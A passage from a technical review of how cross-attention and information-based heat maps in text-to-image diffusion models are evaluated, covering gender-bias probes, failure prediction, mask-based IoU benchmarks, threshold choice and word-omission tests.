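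The scores don't show how often the model draws women when asked simply for "a doctor", because every prompt specified the gender. They measure association between words and are calculated partly from BERT's word probabilities, so a difference between "male" and "female" could come partly from BERT. Each prompt also had only one image, so the striking figure for "male doctor" describes a single picture. The scores do match familiar stereotypes, so it is reasonable to investigate further.

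### Gender words and the rest of the picture

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tested the effect of gender words on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. They took photo captions that mention a "person" or "people" and made two more versions of each, one with "woman" or "women" and one with "man" or "men". They then generated an image from each of the three versions, using the same starting noise. The largest of their five sets of prompts had 51,219 such triplets.

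In every set and model, the images from neutral prompts were more similar to the images of men than to those of women. For one set of captions in version 2.0, a standard measure of visual similarity averaged 0.581 with images from the masculine prompts and 0.545 with images from the feminine ones. The gap already existed in the text encoder's output.

The objects around the person also changed. Wu and colleagues scored each object from 0, if it appeared only with feminine prompts, to 1, if it appeared only with masculine ones. In one set of images from version 2.0, "baseball team" scored 0.91, "child" 0.31 and "salad" 0.22. Since the prompts differ only in the gender word, these differences are evidence that the word affects which objects appear. The differences persisted when they generated images for a single caption from 1,000 different starting points, so a few unusual images can't explain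 them.

Wu and colleagues next used attention maps to find out whether the gender word mainly changes objects that the prompt names, objects that it implies, or the background. They called an object "guided" if the DAAM region of at least one noun covered enough of it. In a picture of a picnic, for example, a basket inside the region for "picnic" is guided, even if the prompt doesn't mention a basket. Grass outside all the regions is "independent".

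This label is based on association. A shirt lies inside the region for "man" because the man is wearing it, which doesn't establish that the word "man" produced the shirt. The test also measures only how much of the object the region covers, so a region that covers the whole picture would count as guiding everything in it.

DAAM regions can miss a word's influence as well as overstate it. For objects named in the prompt, Wu and colleagues found no significant gender difference in most of their sets. Unnamed objects, both guided and independent, did differ significantly. In one set of captions, plain backdrops appeared mostly with women and stone buildings only with men. The gender word therefore changed objects outside the regions of all the nouns, including its own.

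The grouping has some errors because Wu and colleagues used software to detect the objects. When people checked 100 images, they found that the software had often missed visible objects, such as a street. These misses could put some objects in the wrong group, but they don't affect the comparison of prompts that differ only in a gender word.

### Overlap as a measure of bias

By contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) treated the overlap between two maps as the bias itself. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the face of a person in one of 20 professions and generated 100 images for each profession. Since the prompts didn't mention gender or race, the overlap can at most be an association inside the model.

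Chance alone produces some of this overlap. Each word's region is the top-scoring 30% of pixels. Two such regions placed at random would share 9% of the picture and together cover 51%, for an IoU of about 0.18. The measured averages, 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race, are clearly above this level, as expected if both words tend to match the face.

If overlap measured bias, it should be higher for professions where the model mostly draws one gender. Chakraborty and colleagues measured that imbalance as the difference between the shares of men and women, where 0 is an even split and 1 means all the faces are the same gender.

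| Profession | Overlap with gender | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.175 | 0.880 |
| Driver | 0.214 | 0.680 |
| Nurse | 0.404 | 1.000 |
| Journalist | 0.434 | 0.020 |

The overlap for "mechanic" is no higher than chance, although nearly all the mechanics have the same gender. "Journalist" has one of the highest overlaps, although its gender split is almost even. Across all 20 professions, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between overlap and gender imbalance, which is weak and negative, when a positive correlation was expected.

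Chakraborty and colleagues read this mismatch as a sign of hidden bias that counting faces would miss. It could equally mean that overlap measures something other than bias. They support their reading by comparing "race" with eight other words. "Ethnicity", the closest in meaning, overlapped most (0.40), while "language" overlapped much less (0.25). This suggests that words with similar meanings have similar maps, but it doesn't test for social bias.

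Their method for reducing overlap steers the latent during generation. It lowered the average gender overlap from 0.363 to 0.215, but the imbalance fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. An older method that rewrites the prompts to alternate between genders cut the imbalance to 0.14, while the overlap rose to 0.393. Steering reduced the racial imbalance more, from 0.82 to 0.38. So changing the latent to reduce overlap can change who appears in the pictures, but overlap and imbalance can also move in opposite directions. An audit that reported only one of them would miss much of what the other measures.

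### Predicting failures before the image is finished

A map can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't show cause. If attention in the early steps is associated with a bad result, a program can stop the run and start again from different noise.

Cui and colleagues trained a network on attention maps to predict an image's ImageReward score, which estimates human preference. On 5,000 new prompts for SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was already around 0.5 at step 1 of 25 and reached 0.69 to 0.76 by step 5, depending on the model. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt rather than the progress of the particular run, since a prompt listing many objects will produce different maps from a prompt for a simple portrait.

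Choosing among different starting points for the same prompt is a better test of whether the maps contain information about the run. When Cui and colleagues used their network to pick the most promising of ten, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.1. These results support using the maps to predict general image quality. For missing objects, Cui and colleagues offer only examples of scattered attention.

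Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, predicted missing objects directly. They generated nearly 45,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, using 11 starting points per prompt, and used an object detector to label what was missing. When a prompt named four objects, version 2 drew all of them only 30.6% of the time. But for 79.9% of these prompts, at least one of the 11 images contained all four objects, so starting again is often worthwhile.

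Their network considers one object at a time. It receives the object's name, its attention map and a draft of the finished picture, which comes from removing all the predicted noise in one go. Betti and colleagues retrained it without each of these inputs and tested it at step 25 of 50:

| Inputs | Missing objects detected | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Name and attention map | 62.4% | 93.8% |
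| Name and draft picture | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| All three | 77.0% | 93.4% |

The attention map has some predictive value, but adding it to the name and the draft improves each figure by only about two percentage points. Most of the information it gives about a missing object is already visible in the draft. This is consistent with scattered attention being largely a symptom of an object that isn't forming, though it doesn't rule out attention as a contributing cause.

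The predictions are useful either way. In a test with five objects per prompt and up to five restarts, the share of images with at least four of the objects rose from 11.7% to 19.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers, it rose from 42.8% to 51.7%. The gain comes from trying new starting noise, not from correcting the attention.

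Testing whether attention helps an object appear requires changing the attention. Attend-and-Excite does this by adjusting the latent during generation so that the most neglected object's word receives more attention. In the same five-object test, it produced at least four objects in 28.0% of images, compared with 11.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without it. This suggests that adjustments that raise a word's attention can restore its missing object. But the adjustments change the latent itself, so the object may return because the latent now contains the beginnings of it, and the higher attention may be a result of that change.

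## Scoring maps against known object locations

Of the three questions people ask about a heat map, the easiest to check is where the object is, because the map can be compared with an outline of the object. Nearly all published scores for attribution maps come from tests like this. Most are mean IoUs, but scores from different tests are not directly comparable. DAAM's range from 6% to 75%, depending on the pictures, the model and the rule that turns a heat map into a region.

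### From heat map to score

Researchers first choose pictures, either photographs or a model's own output, and a word for each object they want to locate. They also need a mask for each object, the set of pixels it covers, which they draw by hand, take from a dataset or get from another model. Next, they turn each heat map into a region. For a single object, they usually mark every pixel above a threshold. For several objects, they often give each pixel to the word whose map is highest there, which works only if the maps share a scale. Finally, they compute the intersection over union (IoU) of each region and its mask, and average the scores.

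The result means little without the score a useless map would get. Marking the whole image gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture, so a whole-image score of 20% means that the objects cover a fifth of the picture on average. This baseline is easy to beat. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heat maps for programs that spot AI-generated pictures, argues for comparing maps with the best trivial control instead of a random map. A map based only on position is an obvious candidate for that control, since annotated objects tend to be near the centre of the image, as *READ* (2026) notes for video.

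Suppose an object is a centred square covering 20% of the image. A control that always marks a centred square covering 30% of the image gets an IoU of 0.67 without using the image or the word, while marking the whole image gets 0.20.

### DAAM on generated pictures

In 2022, Tang and colleagues generated a set of 100 pictures, COCO-Gen, from captions in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. For a second set, Unreal-Gen, they randomly swapped nouns between captions to create prompts that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Two annotators outlined every object in the 200 pictures that matched a countable noun in the prompt. The table gives mean IoU in percent, first for the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels and then for all nouns.

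| Method | COCO-Gen, 80 classes | COCO-Gen, all nouns | Unreal-Gen, 80 classes | Unreal-Gen, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

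At a threshold of 0.4, DAAM scores about three times as high as marking the whole image. On COCO-Gen, it scores 11 to 14 points below CLIPSeg, which, unlike DAAM, was trained on human masks. DAAM loses only two to four points on the scrambled captions, so its accuracy depends little on familiar combinations of objects.

Mask2Former was also trained on human-drawn masks, but only for COCO's 80 classes. Its score drops from 84.0% to 32.5% on all nouns because it can't label objects outside those classes. The ratio of the two scores, 0.39, suggests that about 39% of the outlined objects belonged to those classes and that it scored zero on the others. DAAM's lead over it on all nouns therefore comes from a larger vocabulary rather than more accurate outlines. The comparison with STEGO, which groups pixels without masks or text, is also uneven, because DAAM is given the name of the object to find.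 Tang and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason DAAM scores higher than STEGO.

The test lacks a control that scores the map of a different word from the same prompt against the object's mask. This would show how much of the 60.7% depends on having the right word. In the syntax experiment by Tang and colleagues, the regions of unrelated words had a mean IoU of 47.5% with each other, so the wrong word's region may also cover a good part of the object. The test also leaves out nouns whose objects the model failed to draw, although DAAM marks a region for those as well.

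Tang and colleagues also tested whether the sum needs maps from every step and layer. They recomputed the score using only the first n denoising steps, then only the last n, and did the same for the grid sizes. All the steps and layers appeared to help. This shows that location information is spread widely through the network, but not that equal weights are best. Zhou and colleagues give the coarsest maps 15 times the weight of the finest ones because they find that the coarse maps contain more information about what an object is. A layer that improves the outline may also have little effect on the generated image.

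### Ratings for words without an outline

Most verbs and adverbs have no outline to score a map against, so Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the maps. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, generated a picture and a map for each word, and asked how well the highlighting reflected the word. Three raters scored each map from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5), or marked the word as too abstract or the picture as too poor to judge. The researchers excluded any word that at least one rater marked "too abstract", which left six parts of speech with enough judgements.

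The median of each map's three ratings, averaged by part of speech, ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good" (4), while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair" (3). Over 80% of the maps for numerals and adverbs, and over 90% for the rest, were rated at least "fair".

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that several maps could explain the same word. In one of their pictures, the map for "quickly" could pass for a map of "running". They say they wanted to demonstrate plausibility, not to compare the quality of different maps, and the ratings do support plausibility. But a rater who sees a runner's legs highlighted beside the word "running" may approve of any map that covers the runner. Mixing in maps from other words, without telling the raters, would have shown how often they rejected a mismatched map.

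### Attention and information on photographs

Kong and colleagues tested both kinds of map on real photographs in 2023. They searched COCO's validation set for objects named in the caption, which gave 6,927 combinations of photograph, caption and object across 79 classes. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 without guidance and scored the DAAM and conditional mutual information (CMI) maps for each object's name. The scores are again mean IoU in percent.

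| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Attention (DAAM) | 37.9 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| CMI | 21.7 | 32.3 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| "Attention+Information" | 38.0 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 42.8 |

Attention scores about two points higher than CMI at 50 steps or more. The standard errors are around 0.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kong and colleagues attribute CMI's lower score to its focus on details specific to the object rather than the object as a whole.

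Despite its name, "Attention+Information" is DAAM applied to a different set of noisy pictures, and it uses no mutual information. Ordinary DAAM collects attention over consecutive steps, each working on the result of the last. For "Attention+Information", Kong and colleagues drew noise levels independently, as they do for CMI, added fresh noise to the photograph at each level and recorded the attention there. They conclude that the information-theoretic process helps attention capture features. That is fair if "process" means this way of sampling noise, but the gain is not evidence that information maps contain something attention lacks.

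It also changes the comparison with CMI. When both methods use independently noised copies of the photograph, attention scores 42.8% and CMI scores 33.6%, a gap of nine points instead of two.

Surprisingly, one step of plain attention (37.9%) outscores 200 steps. Kong and colleagues describe the single step as denoising a picture with imperceptible noise, so the denoiser's input is almost exactly the photograph that the annotators outlined. Over many steps, small errors could accumulate until the attention corresponds to a slightly different picture, whereas independent samples start from the photograph each time. That would explain both the drop and the higher score of "Attention+Information", though nobody has tested it directly. CMI needs many noise levels, so its one-step score isn't a fair test.

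Helbling and colleagues later found that the noise level also matters in diffusion transformers. They got their best masks from photographs with moderate noise rather than the cleanest ones.

### Why DAAM gets 60% in one study and 35% in the other

The two studies use the same method but differ in almost everything else. The most important difference is probably that Tang and colleagues scored generated pictures rather than photographs. In a generated picture, the attention comes from the run that produced the object, so the layout and the maps developed together. In a photograph, the denoiser has to recognise an object it didn't generate, using a caption that a person wrote afterwards. OVAM, which extends DAAM to words outside the prompt, scored about 58% on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, so scores near 60% aren't unique to version 2.0.

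The objects in the photographs are also smaller, covering 14.9% of the image on average compared with about 21% in COCO-Gen. The same error lowers the IoU more for a small object. If a map extends one cell beyond a 10 by 10 object on every side, the IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. For a 4 by 4 object, it is 16/36, or 0.44.

Guidance may also contribute. Tang and colleagues used it at the default strength, which may make the named objects more prominent. Kong and colleagues left it out because it can add unwanted content to an existing picture. The masks also differ, with one study drawing its own for the nouns in each prompt and the other reusing COCO's. The step from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 2.1 seems the least likely cause, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Changing only how the noisy copies were made produced a seven-point gain, so a single choice in the set-up can have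 a large effect.

### Choosing the threshold on the test pictures

Both studies chose their thresholds using the masks they were scoring against. Tang and colleagues preferred 0.4, though 0.3 was slightly better for all nouns on Unreal-Gen. For their main range of 58.9% to 64.8%, they used the best threshold in each column. Using 0.4 throughout would lower the bottom of the range only slightly, to 58.3%. Kong and colleagues tried thresholds between 0 and 1 for each method and reported the one with the highest mean IoU.

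Fitting a single threshold to 6,927 examples can't inflate a score much by chance. The bigger problem is that someone making a heat map for a new picture has no mask to tune the threshold with and may choose one far from the best value. In the head-selection study by Park and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered DAAM's score from 75.4% to 62.6%. This 12.8-point drop is more than five times the 2.3 points they gained at 0.4 by using only the 30 attention heads most relevant to animals. Choosing the threshold on separate pictures and then keeping it fixed would give a fairer estimate of what users can expect.

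The same study shows that even the least relevant heads can score fairly well on a benchmark of single animals. At a threshold of 0.3, the 30 heads least relevant to animals scored 66.5%, compared with 74.9% for DAAM and 77.0% for the most relevant heads. A score in the sixties on such images is therefore weak evidence that the chosen heads are related to the word. The benchmark separates the heads better at a stricter threshold of 0.5, where the least relevant heads scored 46.5%.

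### Newer methods on shared benchmarks

In 2025, Helbling and colleagues compared ConceptAttention with DAAM on two collections of photographs. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 pictures, most with one central object. The other has 930 photographs, each with a single kind of object, from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 labelled classes. Besides mean IoU, they report mean average precision (mAP), which needs no threshold. It ranks the pixels by their score in the map and measures how consistently the object's pixels come first.

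| Method | ImageNet, mIoU | ImageNet, mAP | VOC, mIoU | VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 83.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| FLUX.1 attention | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 88.9 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 |

ConceptAttention scores highest in every comparison. On VOC, it leads DAAM with SDXL by 20 points in mean IoU but only two in mAP. The two methods' maps therefore rank pixels almost equally well, and much of the IoU gap comes from the cut-off for marking a pixel as part of the object. Helbling and colleagues set the cut-off at each map's mean, while DAAM's designers used a different rule.

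DINO is a vision network trained without text, and its attention map is the same whatever the word. On ImageNet-Segmentation, it still scores higher than both versions of DAAM in mean IoU and comes within two points of ConceptAttention. When a picture has one prominent object, a method can find it without using the word, so a good score on this benchmark isn't evidence that the map responds to the word.

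These mean IoUs also can't be compared with the earlier ones. On ImageNet-Segmentation, the published figures for the diffusion methods all fit the formula a/(2 − a), where a is the share of pixels classified correctly. ConceptAttention's accuracy of 83.07%, for example, gives 0.8307/1.1693, or 71.04%. The formula arises when object and background are pooled, because each correct pixel then counts once in the combined union and each wrong pixel counts twice. A correct background pixel therefore raises the score as much as a correct object pixel. If an object covers a fifth of the picture, a completely empty map has an accuracy of 80% and a pooled score of 67%, even though its ordinary IoU with the object is 0.

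Photographs with several kinds of object are a better test of whether a map depends on the word. Three studies scored DAAM on the same 1,449 VOC photographs and got very different results. Helbling and colleagues report 11.0% for DAAM and 51.4% for ConceptAttention. Zhou and colleagues report 48.1% for DAAM and 68.2% for their own method, ELBO-T2IAlign. In *MAVISEG* (August 2026), Chakraborty, Che and colleagues report 5.9% for DAAM, 24.8% for OVAM, 46.7% for *Seg4Diff* and 52.7% for ConceptAttention.

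The *MAVISEG* results show how a usable map can score so low. DAAM's mAP on these photographs was 75.7%, higher than ConceptAttention's 71.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that DAAM's maps are informative individually but not comparable across words. Suppose the map for "cat" is 0.06 on the cat and 0.01 elsewhere, while the map for "background" is 0.10 everywhere. The first map separates the cat perfectly, but if each pixel is assigned to the word with the highest score, the whole picture is labeled background. Across the six benchmarks in *MAVISEG*, DAAM has a lower mean IoU than ConceptAttention on all six but a higher mAP on five.

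Zhou and colleagues use an easier procedure. The prompt lists only the classes present in the photograph, and a threshold separates out the background before each remaining pixel is assigned to its highest-scoring class. This may partly explain DAAM's much better result. Most of their own method's gain comes from components other than its likelihood correction. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scores 67.6% on VOC without the correction, which adds 0.6 points. On COCO, where photographs tend to contain more classes, DAAM scores 29.2%, the uncorrected method 39.2% and the corrected method 42.2%.

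A better image generator doesn't necessarily yield better masks. In the same study, the corrected maps scored 69.0% on VOC with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 58.4% with SDXL and 51.7% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhou and colleagues averaged the maps from every layer of the Stable Diffusion 3 family, including many noisy ones, so the decline may be due more to the averaging than to what the newer model represents.

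### Whether an object's mask is the right answer

Much of the recent progress comes from refining maps after extracting them. Zhou and colleagues spread each word's scores along the network's self-attention, which links similar locations. *MAVISEG* passes scores between cells with similar features, averages over noise levels, and compares cells with typical examples of each class. These steps raise ConceptAttention's score on VOC from 52.7% to 57.4%. Trains gain 11.1 points because they have large interiors to fill, while bicycles gain 0.2.

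Chakraborty and colleagues treat hollow interiors as a fault in the read-out, which they are if the goal is to locate trains. But if the network responds to the word "train" mainly at the edges and windows, filling in the hollow map raises its score while making it a less accurate record of the network. A higher score against the mask therefore doesn't show whether filling in the map corrected an error or removed accurate information.

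Information maps raise a related problem because they highlight details such as faces. Kong and colleagues note that areas outside the object can also be informative, as when a vapour trail helps to identify an airplane. A map of the information that the word "airplane" provides about the picture should then include some sky, but scoring the map against a mask of the aircraft treats those cells as errors.

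A faithful map can have a low IoU with the object. Suppose a person covers 600 cells of a 64 by 64 grid, and the word under study affects only 90 of them, on the face. A map that marks exactly those 90 cells is perfectly faithful, but its IoU with the person is 90/600, or 0.15, about the same as for a map that marks the whole image (600/4,096). Sometimes a faithful map has to be larger than the object, as with the adjective "rusty", which altered the shed as well as the shovel.

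A close fit between a map and an object isn't enough to establish that the word caused the object to appear. OVAM scored the same whether or not the caption contained the object's name, and DINO found objects without using any words.

Masks can be unreliable even about location. In one photograph from Helbling and colleagues, the human annotation of a dog includes the gap between its ears and its body. ConceptAttention leaves the gap out, and this lowers the map's score. The grid also limits how well a map can match a mask. In *MAVISEG*, one cell covers 32 by 16 pixels of a street scene from the Cityscapes collection, so a thin object can be narrower than a cell, and no method that reads from that grid can outline it well.

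Still, a mask test does rule out meaningless maps for nouns, since noise would not reach 60.7% when marking the whole image gets 21.1%. Tang and colleagues say their ratings do the same for words like "running", whose maps could otherwise have been "meaningless blotches". A map that finds an object may be all someone needs to crop, edit or label it. A good score is also a reason to investigate influence in the cross-attention layers, since a map unrelated to the picture's contents would be a poor place to start.

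A map that beats the whole-image baseline is better than noise, but it may still highlight whatever is most prominent, regardless of the word. To test for this, one can compute maps for different words in the same picture and check that they differ. *READ* includes such a check for video classifiers. Maps for different target classes from Layer-CAM, an older method, correlated at 0.70 to 0.77, so they barely depended on the class. The correlations for READ's own maps stayed below 0.06. A text-to-image map that passed this check and scored well on crowded photographs could be trusted to locate objects.

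Testing whether a map reflects the model itself requires a reference other than a human outline. *AnswerMap* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, has the model point at the object and checks whether the map has high values there, even if the model points at the wrong place. It then compares how often the answer changes when the highlighted region is deleted with how often it changes when a random region of the same size is deleted. An image generator doesn't give an answer, but a similar test could remove a word from the prompt and check whether the picture changes.

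## Testing maps by changing the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a map shows a word's influence is to delete the word and generate the picture again. If the map for "hat" shows influence, the new picture should differ from the old one where the map is bright and match it where the map is dark. Deleting a word whose map is dim everywhere should barely change the picture. Maps can pass only part of this test, for example by correctly showing that "hat" has more overall effect than "walking" but putting the effect of "hat" in the wrong place.

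### Omitting and swapping words in photographs

Kong and colleagues ran this test in 2023 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs from COCO. A photograph has no starting noise to reuse, so they computed some with a deterministic solver, which adds no fresh noise between steps and can therefore run in either direction. They ran the solver backwards from the photograph for 100 steps, with the full caption as the prompt, to get a grid of noise. Running it forwards from that noise with the same caption almost always recovered the photograph with high fidelity.

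They then regenerated the image from the same noise, but with one word of the prompt omitted or swapped for a similar one. The swapped pairs included "dog" and "cat", "zebra" and "horse", "bed" and "table", and "airplane" and "kite". Most of the photograph's detail usually survived, and only the parts related to the changed word looked different. Sometimes the picture hardly changed.

Kong and colleagues give only example images for swaps, but for omissions they also measured the change as an L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two pictures. They correlated the change with conditional mutual information (CMI) and with attention from DAAM's code, using 100 captioned photographs. The per-image correlation is between each map's total and the total change, taken across photographs. The per-pixel correlation is between the map and the change at each pixel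 of one photograph, averaged over the photographs.

| | CMI | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Per image | 0.34 (±0.010) | 0.24 (±0.011) |
| Per pixel | 0.27 (±0.002) | 0.21 (±0.002) |

Kong and colleagues call CMI a "much better predictor" of change at the image level. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance a straight-line fit accounts for, is about 12% for CMI and 6% for attention. CMI therefore accounts for about twice as much of the variation between images, but leaves about 88% of it unexplained.

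The lead may also be partly due to chance. The margins in the table are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. With 100 photographs, the usual 95% interval is about 0.15 to 0.50 for a correlation of 0.34, and 0.05 to 0.42 for a correlation of 0.24. Because both scores come from the same photographs, the uncertainty in the gap also depends on how strongly the scores correlate with each other. If that correlation were 0.5, a gap of 0.10 would be about one standard error, and detecting it reliably would take around 700 photographs.

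Object size could explain part of both correlations. A large elephant produces more bright cells in the map for "elephant", which raises the map's sum, and it also has more pixels that can change. The object's area alone might therefore predict the total change about as well as either map does. Kong and colleagues don't report that baseline.

### The hospital bed

When Kong and colleagues omitted "bed" from the prompt for the hospital photograph, the bed stayed in the image. The attention map had highlighted the bed, but the word's CMI was low, which correctly predicted this result. The low CMI also fits their explanation that "hospital" already implies a bed.

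But the starting noise could also explain why the bed stayed. It came from this particular photograph and has to specify whatever the caption leaves open, including where the large shapes lie, so it might have preserved a bed-shaped layout even if "hospital" had implied nothing. The low CMI favours the first explanation, that "hospital" already implies a bed, because it includes noise levels at which the bed is barely visible. A better check would be to omit "hospital" as well. If the bed then vanished, the two words would be redundant, and if it stayed, the noise would be preserving it.

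Zawar and colleagues found cases where CMI failed too. When they removed "mouse" from a prompt that also mentioned a laptop, the picture barely changed, although the CMI, mutual information and DAAM maps for "mouse" were all bright. Removing "laptop" changed the picture drastically. The same failure occurred with "cow" in a picture of a giraffe with a cow's face. These are only two examples, and how bright a map looks depends on its colour scale, but they show that a word with a bright CMI map can be removed without changing the picture much.

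The method of finding the noise also has limits. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) tests it under strong guidance with ten paraphrases of each of three captions, using the same ten starting latents throughout, and scores how closely the recovered picture matches the original. For a cat on a wooden table, the average score ranged from 30 to 54 decibels depending on the paraphrase. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in squared error, so the wording alone changed the error by a factor of about 250. For a squirrel on a fence and for Hokusai's *Great Wave*, no paraphrase averaged above about 17 decibels, which is a poor reconstruction.

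Kong and colleagues recovered their photographs well, so this probably didn't spoil their results. Someone repeating the test with strong guidance would need to check the recovery for every picture and compare the edited version with the recovered photograph rather than the original. Otherwise the measured change would include the solver's errors.

### Why a high score does not locate the change

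Kong and colleagues report that omitting a word generally had little effect when its CMI was small, but when CMI was large, the change was sometimes concentrated where the map was bright and sometimes spread over the whole image. In one of their examples, the change correlated at 0.73 with the CMI map and 0.77 with the attention map. In another, omitting one word changed the entire image, and the correlations were 0.25 and −0.21, respectively.

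This happens because each solver step starts from the previous step's output. At the first step, the runs with and without the word start from identical noise, so afterwards they can differ only where the word changes the denoiser's prediction. At the second step, the denoiser receives two slightly different latents, so its predictions can differ even where the word has no direct effect. A small shift in where a horse's back begins may lead to a different horse in a different field. CMI excludes this effect because it always gives the denoiser the same noisy photograph with and without the word.

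Correlation is a poor summary of a rule that holds in only one direction. Suppose that CMI sets an upper limit on the change, and that the change is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and that limit. If CMI values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is only about 0.65, even though low CMI never occurs with a large change. The published correlation of 0.34 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rule that low CMI means little change. A direct test would be to take the words with the lowest CMI and count how often omitting them left the picture intact.

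### Is the comparison fair to attention?

CMI and the omission test both compare the denoiser's predictions with and without the word in the caption. CMI adds up the squared differences on noisy copies of the photograph, while the omission test lets the differences accumulate during generation. Attention weights come from a run with the full caption and involve no such comparison. Some agreement between CMI and the test is therefore built in, which makes CMI's lead of 0.10 look small.

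Given that overlap, there is little reason to use CMI to predict the effect of deleting a word when the picture was generated and its starting noise is known. Deleting the word and generating the picture again takes less than a third of the denoiser runs that a CMI map needs. CMI is more useful for a photograph, or for studying noise levels one at a time.

L2 distance is a crude measure of change for both maps. If every pixel in a 512 by 512 picture brightens by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared differences add up to about 2,600, although most people would barely notice the change. If a black hat of 50 by 50 pixels turns into white sky, they add up to only 2,500. Moving a zebra's stripes sideways by one stripe would produce a large distance too, even though the zebra would look just as good. Both maps score worse when such irrelevant changes dominate the distance, so the true relation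 between either map and meaningful change could be stronger than the table suggests.

Deleting a word can also change what the remaining words mean to the model, because the text encoder mixes information between them. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how often this happens, mainly in a fast version of FLUX.1. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with padding, and generated a picture from the result. They checked whether the picture contained anything from the rest of the prompt that the word or phrase would not produce by itself.

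This happened for about 11% of 15,950 pairs. The figure is approximate because the model that judged the pictures agreed with people in only 81% of the sampled cases of this kind. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table, but if "chair" replaces "table", it produces a swimming pool. Deleting "table" could therefore change which object appears by changing the vector for "pool". A map for the token "table" would not show that effect, even if it recorded attention accurately.

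The procedure that Kaplan and colleagues used also suggests a fairer test for attention maps, which is to encode the full prompt and then replace only the vector for "table" with padding. "Pool" keeps its old vector, so any change in the picture comes from the denoiser's input at the position of "table", which is also where the attention map comes from. Deleting the word from the text instead shows what would have happened if the user had never typed it. CMI uses this kind of deletion, and so did the experiment that scored it against attention.

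### Deleting words from generated pictures

The noise does not have to be recovered for an image that the model itself generated. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, worked with images generated by Stable Diffusion. They recorded cross-attention throughout denoising, turned it into a map for each token, and then removed one word at a time from the prompt while keeping the random seed fixed. For every attention head, they measured the divergence between the distributions of contributions over the tokens before and after the removal. They call this divergence the "spike score" and use it to trace a change in meaning to particular heads and parts of the network.

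They present the removals as a way to establish causal faithfulness, and a fixed seed does make the two pictures comparable. However, the spike score measures a change inside the network rather than in the picture. Removing a word also redistributes its attention weight to the other tokens, even if nothing else changes. In the earlier example of "cat", "hat" and the end token, this redistribution alone produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.28 nats when "hat" is removed. A score calculated from such weights would need a correction for this effect. A head with a high score also may not have altered the picture, so the scores should be compared with the changes in the image itself.

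Changing the prompt partway through generation gives more information about when a word matters. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) inserts a concept at different steps and records whether it appears in the final picture. Its attention maps for SDXL tend to be stronger and more compact when the concept is inserted at a stage where insertion usually succeeds. The maps all share one colour scale, so their brightness is comparable. The sharper attention could again be a result of the concept's appearance rather than its cause. The same design could also help with the problem of global change. Deleting "hat" only after the composition has settled should leave the rest of the scene in place, although the test would miss what the word did earlier.

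### Gradients, differences and Shapley values

Several other methods measure influence more directly than attention does. Tang and colleagues rejected two of them for DAAM, gradients because they require too much computation and perturbations because they disrupt the image too much.

The first objection holds for a backward pass per pixel, but a directional derivative takes less computation. It measures how all the pixels respond when one word's vector moves slightly in a chosen direction, such as towards padding. Each word needs one forward pass through the generation, with some extra computation at every step. The resulting map shows the word's influence only for a tiny change. A picture may barely change when "hat" is weakened slightly, but still lose the hat when the word is removed.

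*Integrated gradients* deals with this by following the whole path. It starts from a baseline, such as padding in place of the words, moves gradually to the real prompt and adds up the gradients on the way. With F for the quantity we want to explain, x for the real input and x′ for the baseline, the score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ da, evaluated at x′ + a(x − x′) for a from 0 to 1

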